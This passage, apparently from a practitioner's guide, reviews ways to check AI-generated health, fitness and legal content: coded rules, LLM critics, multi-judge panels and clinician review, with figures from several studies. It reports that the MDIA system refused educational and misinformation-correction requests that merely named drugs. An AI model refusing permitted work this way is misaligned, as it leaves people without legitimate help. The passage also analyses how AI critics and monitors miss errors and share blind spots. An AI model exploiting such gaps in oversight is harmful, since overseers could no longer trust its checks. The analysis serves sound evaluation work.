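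Timing caused trouble for a similar reason. NICE recommends offering a pancreatic protocol CT scan *before* draining the bile duct. To express that, the code needs to treat draining as a separate action and have a way to put the two actions in order, but the model consistently failed to separate draining. A draft with the right scan at the wrong time would therefore pass. Other statements, such as the one that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to PET-CT scanning, produced no rule because they aren't about individual patients. The model rarely invented details. The clinicians found one invention in the pancreatic rules, a "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline had only "CT".

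On the 20 patients, most of the wrong recommendations came from errors in the patient facts, not the rules. The model had missed a fact in the description or added one that wasn't there, so rules failed to fire when they should have or fired when they shouldn't have. The solver makes omissions worse because it treats anything missing from the facts as false (the closed-world assumption). If nobody recorded whether a patient has lost weight, the program assumes the patient hasn't. A safer design would record "yes", "no" and "unknown" separately and send any item that depends on an unknown to a person.

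The 20 patients together activated only about 64% of the rules, so an error in the rest would not have lowered the scores. Writing at least one test patient for every rule is tedious, but someone who knows the guideline can do it for 40 rules in an afternoon.

### From rulebook to video

Saha and colleagues' system, KD-Judge, checks athletes rather than texts against competition rules. In functional fitness contests, a judge counts only the repetitions that meet a written standard. The system retrieves the relevant pages from two rulebooks, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, extracts the conditions for starting, completing and failing a repetition. The model then converts these conditions into geometric criteria, such as an angle of about 180° at each joint for "hips and knees fully extended". A person checks the result and removes redundant conditions, such as the ankle angle when the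 hips and knees already show that the athlete is upright.

Ordinary code judges each repetition. A separate vision model locates the athlete's joints in each frame of the video. The code begins tracking a repetition when the start conditions hold and checks the requirements until the end conditions hold. The repetition counts only if the athlete met every requirement.

Four people with experience of the sport rated the rules GPT-4.1 extracted 0.92 out of 1, on a scale that gave most weight to faithfulness and completeness. Saha and colleagues tested the judging on 64 videos of squats, deadlifts and double unders, filmed from the front, the side and diagonally. The best F1 scores were 0.90 for squats, 0.89 for deadlifts and 0.83 for double unders.

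Results on new videos would probably be lower than these figures. Saha and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the same 64 videos, and each figure is the best of five vision models at the best camera angle. They also counted a repetition as correctly located if the predicted and true time spans overlapped by as little as 20% of their combined length.

As with the cancer patients, the program often went wrong because it had the wrong facts. The model that scored 0.89 on deadlifts filmed from the side scored 0.55 on those filmed from the front, with the same rulebook. A deadlift judge has to see how far the back leans, and from the front that movement is towards the camera. Double unders were hard because 30 frames per second is too slow to follow the arms through two turns of the rope. None of the vision models could detect a barbell, so the code estimated its position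 from the athlete's hands.

Turning such rules into code can also require numbers that the rules don't contain. "Fully extended" has no number in it, but a program has to decide whether 172° is close enough to 180°. Saha and colleagues searched for the thresholds that worked best, separately for each movement, camera angle and vision model. Their code therefore used empirical thresholds to apply a rule that the rulebook had set by decision. Guideline phrases such as "markedly raised" or "prolonged" will also need thresholds when they are coded, and whoever chooses them should record their name and reasons.

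### Rules from a model's own memory

Facts can also come from a language model itself instead of a source document. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) tests this approach with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1. A program prompts the model about a topic such as Plato, then about the concepts in its reply, and so on. It stores the answers as facts in Prolog, a logic programming language with a notation much like the one above. Experts can then read the facts one by one and correct or delete them, which is much easier than correcting a model.

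Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked ten random lines on each of 25 topics. Claude got 248 of the 250 right and GPT-4.1 got 249. All the topics were famous people, periods and events in literature, philosophy and history, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the models would be on drug doses or training loads.

In another test they loaded 25 generated files into a Prolog interpreter and ran a simple query on each, without errors. This shows that the syntax is valid, but not that the facts are true. An invented fact such as `safe_before(hyperventilation, underwater_swim)` would also load without errors. All of Gupta and colleagues' rules were valid code, including the ones that clinicians marked as wrong.

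Checking facts automatically against a reference was harder than expected. Garrido-Merchán and Puente compared 76 facts with Wikidata, a large public database. The check confirmed 36, appeared to contradict 26, and couldn't test the other 14. When they reviewed the 26 contradictions by hand, they found that 24 were false alarms. For "Hamlet", for instance, the program had looked up the 1948 film and rejected Shakespeare as the author. The check had rejected 24 of the 60 facts found to be correct, a false rejection rate of 40%.

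Rules from a model's memory are also poor tests of that model's drafts, since a draft that passes may show only that the model is consistent. Asking a model for candidate rules is still an easy way to find topics the team has overlooked, as long as someone finds a source for each rule before the team uses it.

### A pharmacy system that knew when to stop

The best-documented case of rules and human sign-off in daily use is MEDIC, a system that Amazon Pharmacy tested in its live operation and that Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. Doctors' prescriptions often contain shorthand, which technicians retype as clear directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain". A mistake can be fatal, and methotrexate capsules meant to be taken once a week are extremely dangerous if labelled for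 daily use.

MEDIC first cleans up the prescription with hundreds of rules written with pharmacists' help. A small language model then picks out the parts, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Finally, ordinary code assembles these into a direction, filling gaps from a catalogue of medicines. Five safety rules can stop it from making a suggestion:

- a part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet;
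- a part has more than one value, such as two different doses;
- there is a dose but no verb;
- there is no frequency;
- the medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

If MEDIC stops, the technician types the direction without a suggestion. Either way a pharmacist verifies the result before the pharmacy sends anything out.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a larger model trained on 1.5 million past directions. Reviewers checked suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted those that would have caused a near miss, an error that the pharmacy catches before it reaches the patient. The larger model produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the roughly 80% of prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion. The larger model did better on these ordinary cases, but MEDIC had fewer near misses overall because it made no suggestions on the difficult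 ones, where the larger model still made suggestions with misleadingly high confidence.

In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the pharmacy's previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. The count also includes only errors that pharmacists notice, so it could have fallen because good suggestions made them less watchful.

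MEDIC seems to have no later published results. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) presents a newer system, PharmGraph-Auditor, as an aid for pharmacists. It has a language model work through each prescription against a structured database of drug knowledge. The most useful lesson from MEDIC applies to any model. When a rule check failed, a person took over the work, and the only loss was the time MEDIC would have saved.

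### One heart-rate rule and two drafts

An invented example shows what a rule check can and can't catch. A team takes the American Heart Association's range for moderate exercise and writes a rule for its upper end:

`reject(Item) :- moderate(Item), age(Item, A), target(Item, H), 10*H > 7*(220-A).`

This rule rejects an item about moderate exercise if it gives the reader's age as A and recommends a heart rate H above 70% of 220 minus A. The tens and sevens are there only to avoid decimals. A second rule rejects items that recommend a heart rate below the lower limit for moderate exercise.

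The first draft reads: "At 50, keep your pulse at about 140 on your brisk walks to get moderate exercise." The program extracts an age of 50 and a target of 140, then rejects the draft because 10 × 140 = 1,400 is more than 7 × 170 = 1,190. The rejection is correct because 140 is 82% of the estimated maximum of 170, which is vigorous exercise.

The second draft reads: "At 50, and with a beta blocker for your blood pressure, aim for a pulse of 105 to 115 on your brisk walks." Both numbers are between 85 and 119, so the draft passes. But beta blockers slow the heart. Suppose the medicine keeps this person's pulse from going above 130. Then 105 to 115 is 81% to 88% of the real maximum, which is vigorous exercise or harder, and a moderate range would be 65 to 91. A doctor quoted in the American Heart Association's *How do beta blocker drugs affect exercise?* warns people on these drugs not to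 overdo it by trying to reach their previous heart rates.

In a note below its table, the heart association explains that some medicines lower both the maximum heart rate and the target zone, and tells people who take medication to ask a health professional. The team coded the table but left out the note. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same mistake when it dropped "urgent" from a cancer rule.

It is better to add a separate rule than to change the existing one. The new rule would hold back every item that gives a numerical target to someone on a beta blocker, and a reviewer could then replace the number with a measure of effort. Mayo Clinic's *Beta blockers* suggests the Borg scale, on which people rate how hard the exercise feels. Limiting the existing rule to people who don't take a beta blocker would make things worse, because the second draft would then pass with any number in it, even 160.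 The team can't put in a lower range either, because the drugs affect people differently and a doctor may need an exercise test to set a new target.

A third draft might not mention medicines at all. Under the closed-world assumption, the reader then counts as someone who takes none, although the item may later reach thousands of people who do. The team therefore needs a rule that any stored item with a heart-rate target must include a warning about medicines that slow the heart. A program can find the words "beta blocker" but can't easily tell a warning from a sentence such as "you can ignore this if you take beta blockers".

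### Rule coverage

Rule coverage is the share of claims in a set of items that at least one rule tests. It differs from the 64% in the cancer study, which was the share of rules that the test patients activated. A team can test every rule and still have low coverage if its items are mostly about topics the rules don't address. For example, an answer about stroke technique could pass all 12 rules of the swimming dataset because none of them applies to it.

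High coverage isn't always worth the effort, because some errors are much more dangerous than others. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system in which several models work together on medical questions. The system checks its written material against a table of about a dozen dangerous combinations, such as loperamide (a diarrhoea medicine) for someone with a fever, or the acne drug isotretinoin in pregnancy. Depending on the case, it refuses to write the text or adds a warning. A table this short leaves most combinations of drugs and conditions unchecked, but an expert can review all of it in an hour.

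The same system also refuses too much. It refused educational requests and requests to correct misinformation when they merely mentioned drug names. A check that reacts to a drug's name, regardless of what the text claims about the drug, will also reject proper warnings.

A program that checks heart-rate advice can misread a claim in many ways. "Never let your pulse reach 140" is sound advice even though it contains a number above the limit. "Count 20 beats in ten seconds" means 120 beats a minute, which a program looking for the phrase "beats per minute" will miss. "In your fifties" doesn't give an exact age. If an answer covers both moderate and vigorous exercise, the program may match a correct number to the wrong intensity.

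Tests can overstate how well a language model reads directions. MEDIC's model misclassified only six of 160,484 parts in 10,000 test directions, but Pais and colleagues had generated those directions from the same templates and word lists as most of the training data. On real past cases, MEDIC caught 95.1% of technicians' typing errors. Pais and colleagues report that it caught a smaller share in live use, which they attribute to factors such as unpredictable human behaviour and poor data.

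The share of wrong drafts a program catches is the share its rules cover multiplied by the share of relevant claims it reads correctly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the rules cover the error in 30 of them. If the program reads 90% of the relevant claims correctly, it catches 27 of the 100 wrong drafts, even if every rule is perfect. Suppose it also misreads and rejects 15 correct drafts. Of the 958 that pass, 73 are still wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.6%. That reduction may well be worthwhile, particularly if the 27 were the dangerous ones, but "passed all rules" would overstate the reliability of the other 73.

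A team can reduce misreading by having the generator fill in fields for age, intensity, medicines and target along with the text, so that the program doesn't have to search the prose. The fields and the prose can then disagree, so someone has to compare them on a sample. It also helps to record the result of each rule for each item as passed, failed or not applicable. If no rule applied to an item, the program hasn't checked it, and the item's record should show that.

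## Using language models as critics

Rules only catch errors that someone foresaw. A language model used as a critic can flag any claim in a draft, including those no rule covers. In LiveClin, adding a critic raised the physician pass rate for the generator's questions to about that of human-written ones. But a critic doesn't apply a fixed standard as a program does. It may miss an error in one run and find it in the next, and it may flag a correct sentence. How often it makes these mistakes depends partly on how the team sets it up.

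### Design choices

The critic can be the same model that wrote the draft, as in LiveClin, or a different one. Using one model keeps the pipeline simple, but any gap in the model's knowledge affects both the drafting and the checking.

A critic that runs on the same model as the generator can work in the generator's conversation or in a fresh session. In a fresh session, its prompt leaves out the exchanges that led to the draft, including any arguments in the draft's favor. The measured benefit is small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work both ways. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a fresh session takes little extra effort, so a team may as well use one.

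The team must also decide what to put in the critic's prompt. A critic that receives only the draft can check it only against what the model learned in training. A critic that also receives the source can compare the two, but if it may use nothing else, it will approve mistakes that the draft copied accurately from the source. The team can address this by making two separate calls, one that compares the draft with its source and one that compares it with the safety rules.

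Another choice is between one overall verdict and a separate judgement on each criterion. Overall scores can be nearly useless for telling strong papers from weak ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models were given the text without figures or authors' names. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances, while the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

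Specific instructions helped somewhat. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, and the models found 12.1% of them with a general review prompt. With a prompt to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results, and the claims about figures with the figures, they found 22.2%. Newer models would probably find more, but adding a list of comparisons takes little effort with any model. With separate judgements, the next reviewer can also see why an item failed.

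Finally, a critic can be limited to rejecting drafts, or it can also rewrite them or return them with comments. A critic that only rejects can't introduce new errors, but it throws away good items with small faults. Rewriting saves those items, but a rewritten item is a new draft and must go through every check again. Song cites earlier research in which models became less accurate when they corrected their own answers without outside feedback. Repeated rounds of revision also favour whatever the critic accepts, including errors it can't detect.

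### One model twice or two models once

Song directly tested whether a second model helps. Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including false facts, contradictions and missing parts. The reviewers were Opus itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song tried ten set-ups that differed in the model, the session and whether the reviewer received the original request. Each set-up covered every text three times, for 900 sessions in total. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

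One fresh-session review by Opus and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh-session reviews by Opus. The difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total to only 58.0%.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where no session failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash also differed from Opus, but it was a cheaper, lighter model, and its F1 score was 24.0% when it received the original request and 27.0% when it didn't. A team probably gains little by adding a weak critic just for variety.

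The size of the gain is also uncertain. Opus found 56 errors in its first fresh-session run, 37 in its second and 29 in its third, and the main comparison uses the best of these. Mixed pairs still did better across all the runs, finding between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Opus reviews, but a team that repeated the experiment might well get lower figures.

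The records also have problems. Song, the only author, excluded one run of 30 sessions in which Opus reviewed its work in the original conversation, because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. He also excluded 14 failed calls. The remaining Opus records contain no raw output, so nobody can check them fully. In the first fresh-session run, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the answer key was in Korean. The matching program relied partly on shared keywords, so it may have missed some of Opus's correct findings and exaggerated the advantage of adding GPT-5.4.

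Most of the material was about software, which limits what a medical team can conclude. The tutorial results are probably more relevant to such a team than the code results. On tutorials, all six set-ups with a different model had higher F1 scores (30.1% to 42.1%) than any of the four with Opus (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, fresh-session reviews by Opus did best. Song also reanalysed public results from another error-detection test, which used models from early 2024. In that test, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the same model, and the true difference may be zero.

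A second critic model from another company is therefore worth trying, particularly for prose, but a team should test how much it adds on the team's own items. The test should compare one review from each model with two reviews from the better model, since both options use the same number of calls.

### Why two critics miss the same errors

A second critic helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose 100 drafts are wrong and each of two critics misses 30 of them. If their misses are independent, the second critic also misses 30% of the 30 drafts that got past the first:

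0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

Nine wrong drafts then pass both critics. But suppose the second critic misses 70% of the drafts that the first one missed:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

Now 21 wrong drafts pass. In both cases each critic catches 70% of wrong drafts on its own, so a team that tested the critics separately couldn't tell the cases apart. The team has to give both critics the same wrong drafts and count the ones that both miss.

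In the headline pair from Song's results, Opus missed 94 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of those 94, or 69%. The overlap was milder than in the invented example, because GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors anyway. If the two models had missed errors independently, 36% of the errors would have been missed by both, compared with the actual 43%.

Some errors are harder for any reader to find. Models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Song, Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more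 similar errors than other models did.

In a pipeline that drafts questions with answers, a critic that would have given the same wrong answer as the generator will probably approve the draft. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that critics miss 60% of errors. Multiple-choice tests also tend to include a tempting wrong option, which may make models agree more than they would in free text. Still, better models may make fewer errors but leave ones that are harder for a second model to catch.

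When the same model writes and reviews a draft, its approval is particularly weak evidence that the draft is correct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with themselves. In one kind of test, a model gave an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate call, whether the example was valid. They compared these results with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the analysis adjusted for their scores on standard tests. The study covered only ten models and did not establish a cause, but it does not support the idea that a model's approval of its own draft makes the draft safer.

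### Errors that critics overlook

Language models used as critics find contradictions more easily than omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Critical or Compliant?* with six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took sound step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about images and either removed a necessary step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They then asked the models to find the error.

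Depending on the model, the critics detected 30% to 68% of omissions, 50% to 88% of invented details and 70% to 94% of contradictions. Repeating the question did little to help them find omissions. In a test with five runs on each of 50 explanations per error type, every run found the contradiction, but in 58% of the explanations with an omission, none of the five runs found it.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a generic prompt, the critic detected 31% of omissions. With a prompt that listed the possible types of error, it detected 79%. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of the sound explanations, so listing the error types seems to improve detection without adding false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. Park and colleagues contradict themselves about which prompt produced their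 main figures, so it is unclear how much better those models could do with a better prompt.

Moral judgements about images are very different from medical advice, but critics also struggle to find omissions in other material. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4, given the original request, found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions. The model judges in the test on medical notes described earlier also missed most omissions. Omissions caused most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests, so critics are weakest at finding the errors that most often do serious harm.

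A team can make omissions easier to find by giving the critic a list of what the item must contain. For advice on breath-hold training, the list might include direct supervision, a point at which to stop, and a warning against hyperventilation. The critic then searches for each requirement, rather than for anything that might be missing, and either quotes the sentence that meets it or reports that there is none. The list has to come from an expert or a trusted source, and it only helps the critic find omissions of things on the list.

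### Unfounded criticism

A model told to look for faults will often report some even if the text is sound. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) prompted six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, to give a statistical review of single claims. All six criticised every claim, valid or not. A pipeline that rejected any criticised claim would have rejected all of them, including the valid ones.

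The specific reasons the models gave were more informative. One false claim gave a 95% confidence interval just 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, which is far too narrow. The models identified that flaw in at least 95% of their reviews. They rarely identified another flaw, a p-value lower than the statistical test could produce, and the best model did so in 23% of its reviews. A critic should therefore have to quote the faulty sentence, explain what is wrong with it and, where possible, cite a passage that contradicts it. A program can at least confirm that the quotations exist.

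The models also did much worse when combining several sources. Pradhan and Goley put the same claims into a workplace discussion with three other sources and asked for a single estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible confidence interval in 29% of its responses, and about half of those still endorsed the source. This is a reason to check claims separately before a generator combines them into a recommendation.

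Naming the exact statistical checks in the prompt had mixed effects. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate on a scale where 0 was the other sources' average and 1 was the suspect source's figure. They conclude that the prompts produced "blanket skepticism", because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics but only 0.04 for valid ones.

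Medical text shows the same tendency to find fault. For *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedFact*, collected 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half with one error. They tested 20 models and found that many flagged correct texts as wrong. The precision and recall of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model in its May 2025 version, imply these rates:

| Set-up | Wrong texts flagged | Correct texts flagged |
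|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 91% | 75% |
| With three retrieved reference texts | 87% | 49% |
| With several agents working together | 98% | 83% |

These rates are worse than a team should expect on ordinary drafts, because the researchers had removed the texts that all seven of their screening models judged correctly. But the differences between the rows are still useful. Retrieved texts prevented many false alarms but slightly reduced detection. They were unusually relevant, because they came from the same collection as the test texts. Journals and clinical guidelines from outside that collection helped less, and the model located fewer of the actual errors with them than with no references.

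Adding agents increased both kinds of flag. He and colleagues suggest that an agent visibly contributes to a discussion when it points out a possible error, but adds nothing distinctive when it agrees that a text is correct. They did not test this explanation, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a longer discussion among models makes the verdict more accurate.

A critic may also reject a correct draft because its knowledge is out of date. In Song's experiment, a keyword search classed 9.4% of the false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers as errors caused by the reviewer's training. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly objected that a tool or feature didn't exist. A medical critic could similarly reject a newly approved drug, or recommend a heart-rate formula that the latest guideline has dropped. Including the current guideline in the prompt reduces this risk. Unfounded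 criticism is more dangerous if the critic can rewrite drafts, because it can then replace a correct sentence with a wrong one.

### A filter for German law

In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used a critic that could only discard drafts. To make training material for language models that answer questions about German law, they had a generator write questions and answers from the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Social Code and the Basic Law. The questions had four levels of difficulty: direct questions about a section, questions as a client might ask them, short scenarios, and scenarios that needed several sections.

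The critic, a GPT-4 model, received the text of the law and up to five question-answer pairs, and was told to use no outside knowledge. For each pair it answered yes or no and gave a one-sentence reason. It was supposed to reject a pair if the question was vague, if the answer went beyond the text, or if the pair was too similar to another. Of 31,777 candidates, 23,905 remained:

| Level | Candidates | Kept | Share rejected |
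|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct questions | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2. Client questions | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3. Scenarios | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4. Several sections | 441 | 441 | 0% |

The critic rejected 25% of pairs overall, but it could reject a correct pair for being repetitive, so this figure isn't an error rate. Bashir and colleagues write that rejections were concentrated in the two easiest levels, where repetition is most common. However, scenarios had the highest rejection rate. This may be because the generator is more likely to add things the law doesn't contain when it applies the law to a story, but the published counts don't separate the reasons for rejection.

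The zero at level 4 is suspicious. These items were the hardest to write, and each answer depended on several clauses, but the critic's prompt refers to only one. The generator had instructions to write nothing if it couldn't construct a valid scenario, which may have kept the quality high. The critic may also have been unable to judge these items properly. Having a lawyer read 50 of them would help settle the question.

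Judging whether an answer goes beyond the text is hard. In one of the paper's examples, a man asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can access his late brother's belongings, and the answer is that he need not. This is an inference from section 857 of the Civil Code, which states that possession passes to the heir but doesn't mention courts. Whether a critic accepts the inference depends on how strict the critic is, so the prompt needs examples of which inferences to allow.

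Bashir and colleagues don't report an expert check of the pairs they kept, but they show that models trained on those pairs answered legal questions better. Gemma 3, a small Google model, scored 36.8% on open questions about the Civil Code before training and 76.4% after, as judged by GPT-4.1. Training on pairs from a simpler, unfiltered pipeline raised its score only to 46.6%. But the two pipelines also used different prompts to generate the questions, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the critic.

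Having the critic check a draft only against its source suits law better than medicine or sport, where the source itself may be wrong. A statute is the authority on what it says, though other sections and court decisions can change the outcome of a case.

### A panel with safety votes

MoveBench, the test of fitness coaching, uses model judges to grade answers, but the same setup could also filter drafts. Its main developer, the Beijing fitness company Keep, worked with sports experts from a university. Keep has a commercial interest in AI coaching, so independent confirmation of the results would be useful.

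Three language models judge each open-ended answer: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Each receives the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and scores every criterion separately. One criterion for a recovery run, for example, is whether the plan specifies when the user should stop. The final score is a weighted average, with 35% each for Gemini and Claude and 30% for GPT. Giving Claude 60% matched the experts' scores slightly better, but Li and colleagues chose nearly equal weights so that no single judge would dominate.

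The judges vote on safety separately. A judge can flag an answer for giving medical treatment advice, encouraging something harmful such as running through worsening joint pain, or inventing physiology. If at least two judges flag it, the answer gets zero. With a plain average, a well-organised plan could earn enough points elsewhere to make up for dangerous advice.

The number of votes needed to reject an answer should depend on the purpose. Suppose each of three judges independently flags 60% of dangerous answers and 5% of safe ones. Requiring two votes catches 65% of the dangerous answers and wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of the safe ones. Acting on a single vote catches 94% and wrongly flags 14%. Real judges miss some of the same dangerous answers, so a single vote would catch fewer than 94%. The two-vote rule is reasonable for a test that compares models, because false alarms would distort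 the scores. One vote should be enough to send an item to an expert if it belongs to a collection of advice that swimmers will follow.

Li and colleagues compared the judges with experts on 300 criteria from 30 questions. Three experts scored the answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements to produce a reference. Scores within 0.2 of each other counted as agreeing. Gemini agreed with the reference on 76% of the criteria, Claude on 64% and GPT on 62%. Excluding 20 criteria with no comparison result would raise Claude's figure to 69%. The individual experts agreed with the reference on 81% to 86%, but they had an advantage because it was based on their scores.

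The judges' scores also changed when Li and colleagues reran the judges. GPT-5.2 gave average scores of 0.969, 0.859 and 0.756 in three runs. That range of 0.213 is about twice the gap of 0.105 between the best and worst of the 15 models on open-ended questions. Averaging three judges should reduce this variation, but small differences between models in the ranking may still mean very little. In a release pipeline, an item close to the pass mark could pass in one run and fail in the next, so a person should review such items. Li and colleagues give no agreement figure for the safety votes, the most important part of the design for anyone who wants to copy it.

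### Tests against clinicians

In medicine, researchers often use language models as judges with little or no checking by experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies from a search that ran to January 2026. In 13 of them (27%), no human experts helped check the judge. The other 36 involved a median of three experts.

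Experts played different roles in these 36 studies. In some, they scored the same outputs as the judge or wrote reference answers for comparison. In others, they only looked over a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards. The experts ranged from specialists with decades of experience to graduate students, and six studies didn't give their qualifications. The share of studies that properly compared the judge with practising clinicians is therefore lower than 73%, though the review doesn't give an exact figure.

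The studies paid even less attention to blind spots that a judge shares with the model it evaluates. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies and were the only kind of judge in 27. Only two studies tested whether a judge favoured output from its own model family. If a GPT judge and a GPT generator share a gap in knowledge, the judge's scores will be high and consistent and will not reveal the gap.

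In the studies that measured agreement between language model judges and people, it depended heavily on the task. Scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as checking documentation, and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different measures, so these ranges are only a rough guide. Low agreement can also reflect disagreement among the experts themselves. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test developed with 262 physicians, the model judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.57 to 0.71, against 0.57 to 0.73).

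Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced, and a current model may be a much better critic. A team can test its critic by taking 100 items that experts have confirmed as correct, planting one realistic error in half of them, and running the critic on all 100. At least half of the planted errors should be omissions, since those are the hardest to find. The test gives a detection rate and a false rejection rate for the team's own subject, and the team should repeat it whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes on its own, so the detection rate will probably be somewhat too high.

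## Organising expert review

The drafts that reach an expert have already passed the rules and the critics, so most are fine and the remaining errors are the hardest to notice. Finding a few bad drafts among many good ones is tiring, and people often do it badly. Their performance depends partly on things a team can control, such as who reviews, how many drafts each reviewer gets in a day, and what they see before they decide.

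### Errors that physicians let through

In many health systems, a language model drafts replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

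Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four AI-drafted messages that contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

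Medical Economics also reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, quite a few must have edited a draft and left the error in. An edit history therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the part that was wrong.

Clinicians seem to rely less on drafts when the patients are real. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 16-week study of 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians, participants started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. But these figures measure how much text clinicians changed, not how many errors they missed. Reviewing a collection of items is also more like the simulation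 than like a clinic, because the reviewer has no patient waiting and reads one draft after another from the same generator, most of them good.

### Automation bias

Part of the explanation is probably automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, which researchers first described in aviation. In the classic medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

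| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers show that expertise gives only partial protection. They don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern with nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

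People also look less carefully where a machine has flagged nothing. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study is small, but it is relevant because critics are worst at detecting omissions. A reviewer who sees "no problems found" beside a draft that leaves out a contraindication may be less likely to notice the omission than with no critic at all.

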